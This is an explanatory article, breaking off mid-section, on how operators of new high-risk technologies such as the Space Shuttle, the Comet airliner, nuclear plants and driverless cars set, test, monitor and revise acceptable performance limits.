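# How operators of novel high-risk technologies set and revise acceptable performance limits in service

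## What a performance limit is, and why new technologies make it hard to set

A performance limit is a stated boundary on how a system may behave or how people may use it. When the limit is crossed, the operator must act, for example by inspecting or repairing the system, restricting its use or stopping it altogether. Space agencies, airlines, nuclear plants and companies that run deep-sea submersibles all use such limits, and developers of the most capable AI models now write their own version, called capability thresholds. In a mature industry, a limit is usually based on a long record of failures. Operators of a new technology have no such record, so they choose a limit based on analysis and tests, put the system into service, and then have to decide what to do when it behaves in ways they did not expect.

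The American space agency NASA ran into this problem on the Space Shuttle's first flight, in 1981. The crew rode in a winged orbiter attached to a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Those propellants are so cold that thick ice would form on a bare tank, break off at launch and hit the orbiter, so the manufacturer covered the tank in foam. Foam can break off too. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the orbiter Columbia that year, NASA's engineers wrote a specification that ruled out any debris from the tank's "critical zone", on the pad or during ascent, except for material that normal heating wears away. Under a companion requirement, the orbiter's heat shield had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-gram paper clip falling 80 centimetres.

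Columbia came back from that first flight with so much debris damage that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles of its heat shield. Engineers said afterwards that if they had foreseen the shower of debris, they would have had "a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight". By 2003 the shuttle had flown 113 missions, and the Board found that it had not met the debris requirements on any of them.

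The shuttle case illustrates much of the subject's vocabulary. The debris rule was the *baseline*, the original requirement against which people compare later performance. The damage of 1981 was an *anomaly*, meaning performance that departs from what the design or analysis predicted, whether or not harm follows. The *safety margin* is the distance between the permitted condition and the condition at which engineers expect failure. The shuttle's margin depended on the strength of the heat shield as well as on the debris rule, which made the margin look generous on paper because it permitted almost no debris. The Return to Flight Task Group, a panel that checked NASA's response to the Board's recommendations, concluded in 2005 that surprisingly little had been known before the accident about how hard a blow the heat shield could take.

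A *waiver* is formal permission to operate although the system does not meet a requirement. NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021), a procedure for one of the agency's research centres, requires engineering managers up to the centre's chief engineer to approve a waiver of the centre's own requirements. Two safety officials must also approve it if it affects safety. At another centre, managers who want to adapt a requirement must submit an engineering analysis, the alternatives, the effects on cost and schedule, and an assessment of the risk that would remain. NASA's *Waiver Process* explicitly bars managers from calling a requirement inapplicable because it is too hard or too expensive to meet. These procedures keep the original requirement in place and make a named person responsible for the exception.

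Someone must also carry the *burden of proof*. Either the people who want to keep operating must show that it is safe, or the people with doubts must show that it is unsafe before operations stop. NASA's written rule put the burden on those who wanted to fly. Once the shuttle programme listed an event as an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific NASA organisation had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. However, the rule applied only if managers chose to list the event.

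### Requirements, operating limits and accepted risks

People use the word "limit" for both design requirements and operating limits. A design requirement, such as the debris rule, is an instruction to engineers about what to build. An operating limit is an instruction to the people running the system about when to act. In 2005, for example, NASA set 0.5 millimetres as the largest crack with which a panel on the wing's leading edge could safely re-enter the atmosphere. The shuttle's arm-mounted laser sensors could still detect a crack that small, according to FlightGlobal's *Space agency says reduction will not force reworking of vehicle's external fuel tank*, so a crew in orbit could find out whether their vehicle was within the limit.

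An accepted risk is a remaining danger that someone with authority has decided to live with. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced the shuttle programme's definition, which covered threats that were known and understood, could not be completely eliminated, and arose from circumstances unlikely to recur. Debris hit the orbiter on every flight, so it can hardly have met the last condition.

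An organisation can accept a risk even when a requirement is unmet and nobody can firmly quantify the danger. NASA did so in 2005, before the first flight after the Columbia accident. The Return to Flight Task Group recorded that NASA acknowledged it could not eliminate all debris capable of critical damage, analysed the remaining risk and formally accepted it. The tank project listed the gaps in its verification in one new document instead of processing a separate waiver for each. Ice was a particular difficulty because estimates of the chance that it would cause damage serious enough to need a response ranged from about 1 in 100 to one in several tens of thousands, according to Spaceflight Now. Accepting a risk with such a wide range of estimates requires a judgement about the evidence as well as the danger.

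### What novelty changes

Severe accidents in complex systems are rare, which makes them hard to learn from. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that most people and even most institutions working with such a system will never experience one. A short run of successes is also weak evidence of safety. NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times without a failure before it lost Challenger in 1986, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan notes in *System Effects*. If every flight carried the same independent chance of disaster, and that chance was one in 1,000, the probability of 24 safe flights was 0.999 to the power of 24, or about 98 per cent. At one in 100 it was 79 per cent, and at one in ten it was 8 per cent. The 24 safe flights therefore gave NASA little basis for telling a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-1,000 risk.

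Analysts who cannot count failures can try to estimate risk from the probability of each step that leads to one. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback did this for the shuttle's tiles in 1990, in a study that the Board later described. They combined the probabilities that debris or a poor bond would loosen a tile, that the tiles around it would also be lost, that heat would then burn through, and that the burn-through would disable a critical system. They estimated that tile failure would destroy about one orbiter in 1,000 missions, and attributed some 40 per cent of that risk to debris. The Board thought the work valuable, mainly because it showed that about 15 per cent of the tiled area accounted for 85 per cent of the risk, but cautioned that the data were limited and the assumptions simple.

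Yet the figure covered tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia struck a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material, on the leading edge of the wing. Few people had worried about those panels. The Return to Flight Task Group traced the accident to two mistaken beliefs that NASA staff had long and widely shared: that the airflow would carry loose foam around the leading edge, and that foam was too insubstantial to puncture a panel. Foam had come off on earlier flights and done little damage, so there was no obvious reason to doubt either belief. The debris rule may have contributed to the lack of concern, because engineers who assume that a tank will shed almost nothing have little reason to find out what impacts a wing can survive.

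Testing after the accident closed part of this gap but could not close all of it, as the shuttle manager Wayne Hale warned in remarks that Spaceflight Now reported. An impact test shows what happens when a piece of foam hits a panel at a given speed. To predict which pieces would hit, and how fast, NASA relied on a computer model of their path through the air around a climbing shuttle.

Some of the missing knowledge could come only from flying. The Return to Flight Task Group noted that one explicit objective of the first mission after the accident, flown by Discovery in 2005, was to document the debris the shuttle met. NASA had by then redesigned the worst areas of the tank, and its engineers expected the largest pieces to be about the size of a marshmallow. Space.com's *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reports that several chunks were too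 large to be safe. With any new technology that carries people, correcting an estimate in flight exposes the crew to the error in it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become costly and slow. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

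The shuttle's tank fits the pattern. Its designers chose a cheap, light construction that made it infeasible to put the insulation on the inside. By 2005 everyone understood the damage loose foam could do, but no one could see a way to stop all the foam loss without changing the basic design. NASA also gave up its work on stronger wing panels after the government decided to retire the shuttle by 2010.

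Collingridge was writing about society's control over whole technologies. A performance limit is a much smaller thing and, unlike a whole technology, it stays easy to change. NASA could rewrite a permitted debris size in an afternoon, while rebuilding the tank would take more than a month. Changing a limit is therefore a convenient way to correct an early mistake, but it is just as convenient for an operator who wants to avoid paying for a hardware fix.

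*Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the dilemma is real but rejects the conclusion that control is hopeless. New machines often do harm through familiar physical processes, such as emissions and wastes, which regulators already know how to measure. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder cases because their worst failures are rare and follow complicated paths. The article still counts both as successes and credits several layers of backup, competent operators, and a small number of facilities or a highly standardised design, either of which let lessons spread. It adds that understanding improves as operators gain experience with stable systems. The shuttle was a much less stable system. Vaughan describes a vehicle that was still experimental, in which design changes and unpredictable flight conditions caused anomalies in many parts on every mission.

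Much of Collingridge's argument also concerns ways around his own dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, so that people could detect errors and correct them at tolerable cost. He also advised keeping alternatives open, choosing technologies whose performance is insensitive to mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The shuttle programme was close to the opposite extreme, with a handful of orbiters and no other American vehicle to carry crews if they stopped flying.

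### Why limits move, and in which direction

If a first limit rests partly on guesses, it is bound to be revised, and new evidence can favour a tighter limit or a looser one. The crack limit was tightened to 0.5 millimetres, a tenth of the earlier figure. The limit on ice was also tightened. In April 2005 NASA concluded from its analysis that the ice on one joint of the tank's oxygen line was an unacceptable source of debris, and it postponed the launch from May to July to fit a heater.

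There was also a reasonable case for relaxing the original debris rule. Managers can't use a requirement that no flight ever meets to tell a tolerable flight from a dangerous one. A limit on how much debris may come off, based on what the orbiter can survive, is in principle more useful than an unattainable limit of zero. NASA adopted limits of this kind after the accident, and the tank project met the first ones it was given. Then tests showed that the orbiter was weaker than NASA had assumed when it set those limits. The Return to Flight Task Group praised the project's work but concluded that NASA had not met the intent of the Board's recommendation on debris. A minority of its members thought that NASA had met it.

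Outsiders can find it very difficult to tell whether an operator has improved its calculations or relaxed its standards. In 2005 the New York Times, citing internal documents, suggested that NASA had loosened its risk standards so that the shuttle could fly again. Hale denied it. "We're sharpening the pencil", he said of the calculations, in Space.com's *NASA Disputes Claims of Lowered Risk Standards for Shuttle*. A better method and a more lenient one can both produce a lower number, so outsiders can't judge the change from the number alone. They also need to know what the operator has learned since it set the old limit, and whether that knowledge concerns the point at which the system fails.

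A limit sometimes moves even though the operator has learned very little. Vaughan's term *normalisation of deviance* describes how an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from expected performance. She developed it in her work on the Challenger accident, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied it to the foam that destroyed Columbia.

### Who gains and who loses

A looser limit immediately gives the operator more flights and fewer delays, while the harm from a mistake may not appear for years. The manufacturer has a similar interest, since a tighter limit can force it to redesign its product. After 2003, Lockheed Martin, which built the tank under contract to NASA, had to adopt spraying and inspection processes that the Task Group called costly. But manufacturers do not always press for leniency. Before the Challenger accident, NASA discussed with Rockwell, another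 shuttle contractor, how much tile damage it might repair in the field, and the programme manager Arnold Aldrich later recalled that Rockwell had been "very conservative".

A regulator has reason to be cautious, because it gets little credit for the flights that a looser limit allows but shares the blame for an accident. It can act on that caution only if it has its own information and authority. NASA largely oversaw itself, and Vaughan found that its internal safety organisation depended on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

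The people exposed to the danger usually have the least say. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which an innovation benefits identifiable parties immediately, while its harms are delayed and spread across the public. On the shuttle, by contrast, the harm fell mainly on the crew, who had chosen to fly. After the Challenger accident, NASA brought astronauts into management and into the final review before launch, where they took part in signing the launch authorisation. Airline passengers and people who live near a reactor have no comparable role and must rely on a regulator to refuse risks on their behalf.

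## Setting the first limits without service experience

An operator setting a first limit decides which harm to prevent and how much of it to tolerate, turns that target into something people can measure, adds a margin for its own mistakes, and restricts early use until it knows more. The order is not rigid. If nobody can measure the target, engineers often start again from the first step.

Naming the harm determines what evidence will count. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives several examples from computing. For a system that continuously controls something dangerous, engineers can count failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is idle most of the time, so its designers care about the probability that it fails when needed. Flight-control computers are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing,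 which favours a limit per flight over a limit per hour. In air traffic control, frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than a few long ones, so an operator that limited only the total time out of service could meet its limit despite having the more dangerous pattern of outages.

### How much risk to permit

The simplest target is an absolute rate. For equipment on civil airliners, the most commonly quoted limit is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The version Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults. They argue that the limit is less extravagant than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Engineers can divide an absolute rate among the parts of a machine to set a target for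 each. But somebody has to decide what rate is tolerable, and a very low rate may be impossible to verify.

Setting the first limit at parity with the technology being replaced avoids arguing about tolerable risk from scratch, since people already live with the old risk. It suits cases where the existing practice is poor. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could improve on fallible surgeons. For driverless cars, the obvious comparison is the human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes an argument for allowing them on the road even before they reach parity, because they might improve faster and save more lives overall. The counterargument is that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

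However, a limit based on parity depends on a fair comparison. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, criticises developers for comparing cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. It also warns about risk transfer, where a new vehicle could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians, which the average would not show. Some technologies also have no comparable predecessor. There was no established record of carrying tourists to the deep seabed for a submersible company to match.

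A third approach is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which is a general duty in British health and safety law. The operator must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This works without a reliable failure rate for the whole system, and the operator must still make easy improvements after meeting a numerical target. However, the operator usually estimates both the burden of a precaution and the reduction in risk, and outsiders may struggle to check either estimate. The duty also sets no obvious level of risk at which a technology is too dangerous to run. A regulator can set an absolute ceiling on risk and require practicable improvements below it, which seems better than relying on either alone.

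### Turning a target into layers of limits

Control room staff cannot check a target of one failure in a billion hours on a gauge. American nuclear plants use a set of more immediate limits, called technical specifications. Section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) requires each power reactor's licence to include specifications derived from the plant's safety analysis, and allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to add others. The NRC gives the example of a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which then becomes a limit in the specifications.

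The specifications work in layers, and each calls for a different response.

| Layer | What it fixes | What happens when the plant crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The permitted range of a key variable, such as pressure or temperature, that protects the barriers holding in radioactive material | The operator shuts the reactor down and cannot restart it without the regulator's authorisation |
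| Automatic protection setting | The reading at which equipment must act by itself, early enough to keep the plant inside the safety limit | The equipment acts, often by shutting the reactor down; if it does not work as required, the operator must respond and may have to shut down |
| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment and performance needed for safe operation | The operator makes the repair or takes another permitted action within a stated time, or shuts down |
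| Surveillance requirement | The tests, calibrations and inspections that check the other layers | Equipment that fails its test counts as out of service, which normally starts the time allowed for repair |

The ban on restarting without permission, described in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), puts the burden of proof on the operator. Limiting conditions are less strict because they mostly protect backups. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that they generally require all the redundant parts of a safety system to be working, so that a single failure cannot disable it. If one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, the other can still supply power, but the plant is no longer protected against a second failure. A typical specification allows 72 hours for the repair. The operator accepts a somewhat higher risk for three days, which is easier to justify than accepting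 it indefinitely and less disruptive than shutting down for every broken part.

The margin between the setting at which equipment acts automatically and the safety limit must also cover instrument errors and the time the equipment takes to act. This gives engineers a definite basis for its size. However, all the layers depend on the safety analysis. If the analysts have overlooked a way for the reactor to fail, the plant can stay within every limit and still be in danger.

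### What a clean test record can show

Testing is the most direct way to find out whether a new system meets its target. Suppose that each trial has the same independent probability of failure, *p*. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability at 5 per cent:

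(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, the *rule of three*, means that zero failures in *n* trials gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the probability of failure.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the risk of failure is one in 1,000 per trial. The true risk may be much lower, but if it were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident gave a bound of about 12 per cent. One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so an operator that has had one failure needs about 4,700 trials, rather than 3,000, to support a bound of one in 1,000.

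*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads were seeing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without causing a death, a figure found by dividing three by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

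Testing for a more common harm takes far fewer miles. RAND put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But to infer the death rate from that result, the developer must assume that injuries and deaths occur in about the same ratio as they do with human drivers. The assumption would be false for a vehicle that rarely has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian.

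The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has about a 22 per cent chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. An operator that insisted on a clean record would therefore probably reject a car that halved the number of deaths. The operator could allow some deaths and compare death rates instead, but it would then need to drive the car much further to detect a modest improvement.

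### The limits of testing, and the reply

Testing cannot feasibly show that a system meets the most demanding targets. By the rule of three, showing that a flight-control computer fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of failure-free testing. This would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing faults during testing generally doesn't bring faster progress than this. The faults that cause trouble most often tend to appear first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves reliability by less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of about three and a half between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of their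 faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the altered program for a long time.

Before a new system enters service, engineers know how similar systems have performed, and can inspect the design or prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended. That knowledge matters a great deal. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the assessor should give the system an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving the next million. Any confidence that it will survive the million hours must therefore come almost entirely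 from something other than the test.

With a suitable design, the same extra evidence can support a stricter limit. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the structure of a system can reduce the calculation of its failure probability to simple arithmetic. For example, a reactor might have a shutdown system with two channels, either of which can stop it. Testing suggests that the more complicated channel fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is simple enough that it may contain no faults, and the assessor puts the chance that it contains any at one in 1,000. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in a million. To show that by testing alone, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure.

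The weak point is the assessor's figure for the simple channel. If one in 1,000 is a guess, so is the one in a million that depends on it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that the industry did not collect evidence on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The reply also assumes that experience with earlier systems applies to the new one, and that the specification is right, since two perfect channels can carry out the same mistaken instruction.

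Backups can also cause problems. *Design for validation* describes an experimental F-16 fighter with three computer channels that ran without a common clock, because its developers thought synchronised channels would be more vulnerable to lightning and electromagnetic interference. Many of the anomalies in flight tests came from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the system that managed them.

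Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining testing with other evidence supports stronger claims, but that these still fall short for some real systems. In 2011 they thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made enormous simulated tests feasible, but assessors then had to worry about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software checking the answers was correct. They also rejected a single numerical ceiling for every system, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control is vast and interconnected. The argument that other evidence can supplement testing is therefore much more convincing for a simple protective device than for a complicated new machine, which engineers know least about to begin with.

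### The Comet's fatigue test

A test can also go wrong because engineers test something different from what they put into service. The best-known example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to enter passenger service, in May 1952. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50 per cent greater than usual. Every flight pressurised the cabin and then released the pressure. Metal that easily withstands such a load once can crack after thousands of repetitions, which is called fatigue.

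De Havilland's engineers were cautious by the standards of the time. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, when British rules required only one and a third times. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board, which advised on certification, believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail from fatigue in service, so they relied on a single heavy load to show that the cabin could withstand many lighter ones.

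Experts began to doubt this around the middle of 1952, and in 1953 de Havilland tested endurance directly by repeatedly applying the working pressure to the front section of a cabin that it had already used for the pressure tests. The section failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles (some passages of the report give 16,000). The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life, so the margin seemed ample.

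In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers modified many parts of the fleet but did not seriously suspect the cabin, because de Havilland still believed the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about its fatigue life. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a third aircraft in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and 1,830 simulated. The break again began at a window corner.

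The earlier overpressure tests help explain why de Havilland's section had lasted so much longer. Stress was far higher at the window corners than in most of the skin. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the corners stretched permanently, while the surrounding skin sprang back when the pressure was released. The skin then squeezed the stretched spots, so they were under less tension the next time the cabin reached its working pressure. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, calls this process cold-working. In effect, de Havilland had strengthened its specimen against fatigue before the fatigue test began. The aircraft in service had not had this treatment, so their window corners took the full stress on every flight.

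The inquiry called this "at any rate a partial explanation". The specimen was also only part of a cabin, and a stiff bulkhead near its windows may have changed the stresses around them. A de Havilland engineer had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the specimen's life, but thought 18,000 cycles was more than enough to allow for it. The inquiry found his conclusion reasonable, given what people knew at the time.

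The margin was also thinner than it looked because aircraft built to the same drawings vary. The inquiry expected the longest-lived cabin to last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived when stresses were high. If de Havilland's specimen was one of the best, the worst might have lasted only 2,000 flights, even without the effect of overpressure. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board had proposed a fatigue test at one and a third times the working pressure to allow for this variation. De Havilland tested at roughly the working pressure, so its apparent margin of 8,000 flights, which came from one specimen, made little allowance for weaker ones. NASA later made a different mistake about margins when it claimed a "safety factor" for eroding O-rings in the shuttle's boosters.

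British requirements changed in 1956. The FAA notes that manufacturers then had to fatigue-test a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

### Restricting early use

A cautious first limit based on the tank test might have been as low as 340 flights. The test aircraft failed at 3,060 cycles, and if investigators had treated it as the strongest of its type, a nine-to-one spread would have put the weakest at 340. That limit would have grounded both lost Comets well before they broke up. It would also have made the aircraft commercially unviable, and the practical answer would have been to redesign the cabin.

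Even when a limit leaves a technology usable, operators can make an uncertain risk more tolerable by restricting how much they use it. If testing has shown only that the risk of disaster is no more than one in 1,000 per trip, ten trips carry at most about a 1 per cent chance, while 1,000 trips could carry a 63 per cent chance. Trips without a disaster add evidence, but they lower the upper bound on the risk slowly. After 3,000 trials without a disaster, halving the bound takes another 3,000.

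Operators can also limit how bad a failure would be. The separate Part 53 rules for reactors in the eCFR require technical specifications to limit the amount of radioactive material in any system from which an accident could release more than the safety criteria allow. This limit helps even when analysts have badly underestimated the chance of an accident.

Operators can also begin in easier conditions, such as good weather or low speeds. Aviation regulators at first kept twin-engine airliners close to diversion airports, then relaxed the restriction as evidence on engine shutdowns accumulated. But a clean record in easy conditions is weak evidence of safety in hard ones, so an operator cannot simply count those trips towards a wider limit.

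Littlewood and Strigini also suggested that society could openly set a less demanding requirement for some systems early in their lives. Whoever decided this would have to defend the risk as a political choice, without claiming that the tests had proved more than they had.

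## Monitoring in service and classifying anomalies

Once a system is in service, a limit protects people only if someone notices when the system departs from it, compares the departure with the right standard, and reports it to someone who can act. An observation can be lost at any of these steps, as NASA's handling of one piece of foam in 1992 illustrates.

### From observation to decision

When the orbiter Columbia took off on mission STS-50 on 25 June 1992, a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that joined the external tank to the orbiter. Inspectors later found a gouge in the orbiter's tiles 9 inches long, 4.5 inches wide and half an inch deep. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, no shuttle had ever come back with a larger area of tile damage.

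Someone first has to detect and record an event like this. The shuttle discarded its tank on the way to orbit, so engineers could not examine the tank afterwards and relied on photographs. About a third of missions produced no usable picture of the left ramp, and on two others reviewers overlooked foam losses that the pictures showed. Technicians could inspect the tiles of every orbiter that landed, but ice and runway debris also damaged tiles, so they could not tell from a gouge alone what had made it.

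Engineers then compare the observation with a baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make a serious event look ordinary. The 1992 loss clearly violated the original debris rule. But orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles, about 31 of them more than an inch across, so the loss was a large example of something familiar when judged against earlier flights.

Two NASA offices recorded the event as an In-Flight Anomaly, so each had to deal with it before the next launch. The Integration Office in Houston closed its record two days before that launch by calling the tile damage an "accepted flight risk". It noted that the gouge was shallow and blamed the foam loss on gas trapped under the foam. The External Tank Project in Alabama closed its own record on the grounds that foam loss was not a safety issue. The Integration Office had accepted a danger that the External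 Tank Project did not think existed, and the shuttle flew without anyone settling which office was right.

The trapped-gas explanation also deserved more scrutiny. NASA had given much the same explanation for a foam loss in 1990, and its engineers had poked small holes in nearby foam to let the gas out. When foam came off again two years later, they had reason to ask whether they had found the right cause. Experiments for the Board in 2003 suggested that other mechanisms may have been involved.

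An anomaly can also be assigned to managers who can repair the damage but are not responsible for the part that caused it. After the first known loss of foam from this ramp, in 1983, the orbiter's managers repaired its tiles and reported that the anomaly was resolved. Someone else was responsible for the ramp, and the paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam.

If the owner cannot explain an event, they can either close the record or escalate it to someone with the authority to stop operations. Later managers may treat a decision to close the record as a precedent. The hazard report behind the Integration Office's 1992 decision came up again ten years later, when managers were deciding whether to fly after another foam loss. Old decisions would be harder to reuse in this way if the people who closed a record had to write down what new evidence would reopen it.

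### NASA's four labels

The shuttle programme formally defined the labels its managers attached to anomalies. The table paraphrases the four definitions that the Board reproduced.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| In family | A reportable problem that the programme has experienced before, analysed and understood |
| Out of family | Performance outside the expected range, or of a kind that the programme has not experienced before |
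| Accepted risk | A known and understood threat that nobody can completely eliminate, that arises from circumstances unlikely to recur, and that the programme considers tolerable |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A known and understood threat that does not endanger the crew or vehicle |

"In family" and "out of family" describe how familiar a problem is, while the other two labels describe how dangerous it is. A strange reading from a new sensor may be harmless, and a problem that engineers have seen 50 times may still destroy the vehicle. But a manager who hears that a problem is in family can easily assume it is safe.

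The definition of "in family" also had a loophole. Its main sentence required the programme to have experienced, analysed and understood the problem. Another sentence let the programme or a design project treat out-of-limits performance as in family if it had occurred before and they "specifically approved" the label, but did not repeat the requirement for analysis and understanding. An out-of-limits result that had happened once before could therefore be classified as in family or out of family, depending on that approval.

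There is a reasonable case for some such provision, because engineers should not have to investigate from scratch, after every flight, a gauge they know reads slightly high. But the people who granted the approval were also responsible for keeping the shuttle flying, and the definition did not say what evidence they needed. Each time a problem recurred without disaster, it became easier to describe as part of the programme's experience. A safer rule would have let engineers call an out-of-limits result "in family" only if they could explain its cause and say how much worse it could get before something failed.

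### Deciding when a count is too high

When events are common enough to count, an operator can avoid some of these judgements by fixing an alarm rule in advance. Suppose a limit allows one event per 10,000 operations, and the operator checks the count after every 20,000. A system exactly at its limit will average two events per check. Chance alone will sometimes produce more, so an alarm set at three would go off too often.

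If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them when the average is two is given by the Poisson formula:

P(*k*) = e^(−2) × 2^*k* / *k*!

The probabilities of zero to four events add up to about 0.947, so the probability of five or more is about 0.053. An operator that investigates when it counts five or more events will therefore raise a false alarm in about one check in 19 if the system is just meeting its limit.

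Working out how often the rule will catch a real problem is harder. The table gives the chance of an alarm at a single check for three possible alarm levels.

| Events needed for an alarm | System exactly at its limit | Rate has doubled | Rate is five times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 14% | 57% | 99% |
| Five | 5% | 37% | 97% |
| Six | 2% | 21% | 93% |

The operator would quickly detect a fivefold increase with any of these rules, but a doubling is much harder to detect. With the alarm set at five events, the operator has only a 37 per cent chance of detecting a doubling at each check, so detection takes nearly three checks on average. Lowering the alarm to four events speeds up detection but almost triples the false alarms.

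False alarms also accumulate. If the operator checks every month, a system exactly at its limit has about a 48 per cent chance of setting off the five-event alarm at least once in a year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, and managers may want to raise the threshold.

The operator could instead wait for more data. Over 100,000 operations it would expect ten events, and an alarm at 16 would again have a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. This rule would detect a doubled rate about 84 per cent of the time. However, each check would take five times as long, and at the doubled rate about ten extra events would occur in the meantime. That may be tolerable if each event is a cancelled flight, but probably not if each one injures somebody. As a compromise, the operator could set two levels, with an investigation at four events and a halt at six.

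A count of anomalies depends on where the operator has looked. The space shuttle's left bipod ramp lost foam on at least seven of 113 missions, about 6 per cent. But only 72 missions had pictures good enough to show whether foam was lost, and among those the rate was about 10 per cent. Columbia flew five of the seven missions that lost foam, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious pattern. It then found that photographs covered the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30, so the pattern probably came from uneven photographic coverage.

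Counting fails altogether when the harm is very rare. Suppose the limit is one fatal accident per million operations, and the true risk is ten times that. In 20,000 operations, the operator should expect 0.2 accidents and has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. Setting the alarm at a single accident would produce very few false alarms, but it would go off only after people had died.

### Scoring partial accidents

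When disasters are rare, operators and regulators can study *precursors*, events that did no serious harm but completed part of a path to an accident. The American nuclear regulator has done this systematically since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme's start to that summer, shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events since 1969.

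The programme's central measure is the conditional probability of damage to the reactor core. Analysts take what happened at the plant as given and estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well and allow that damage.

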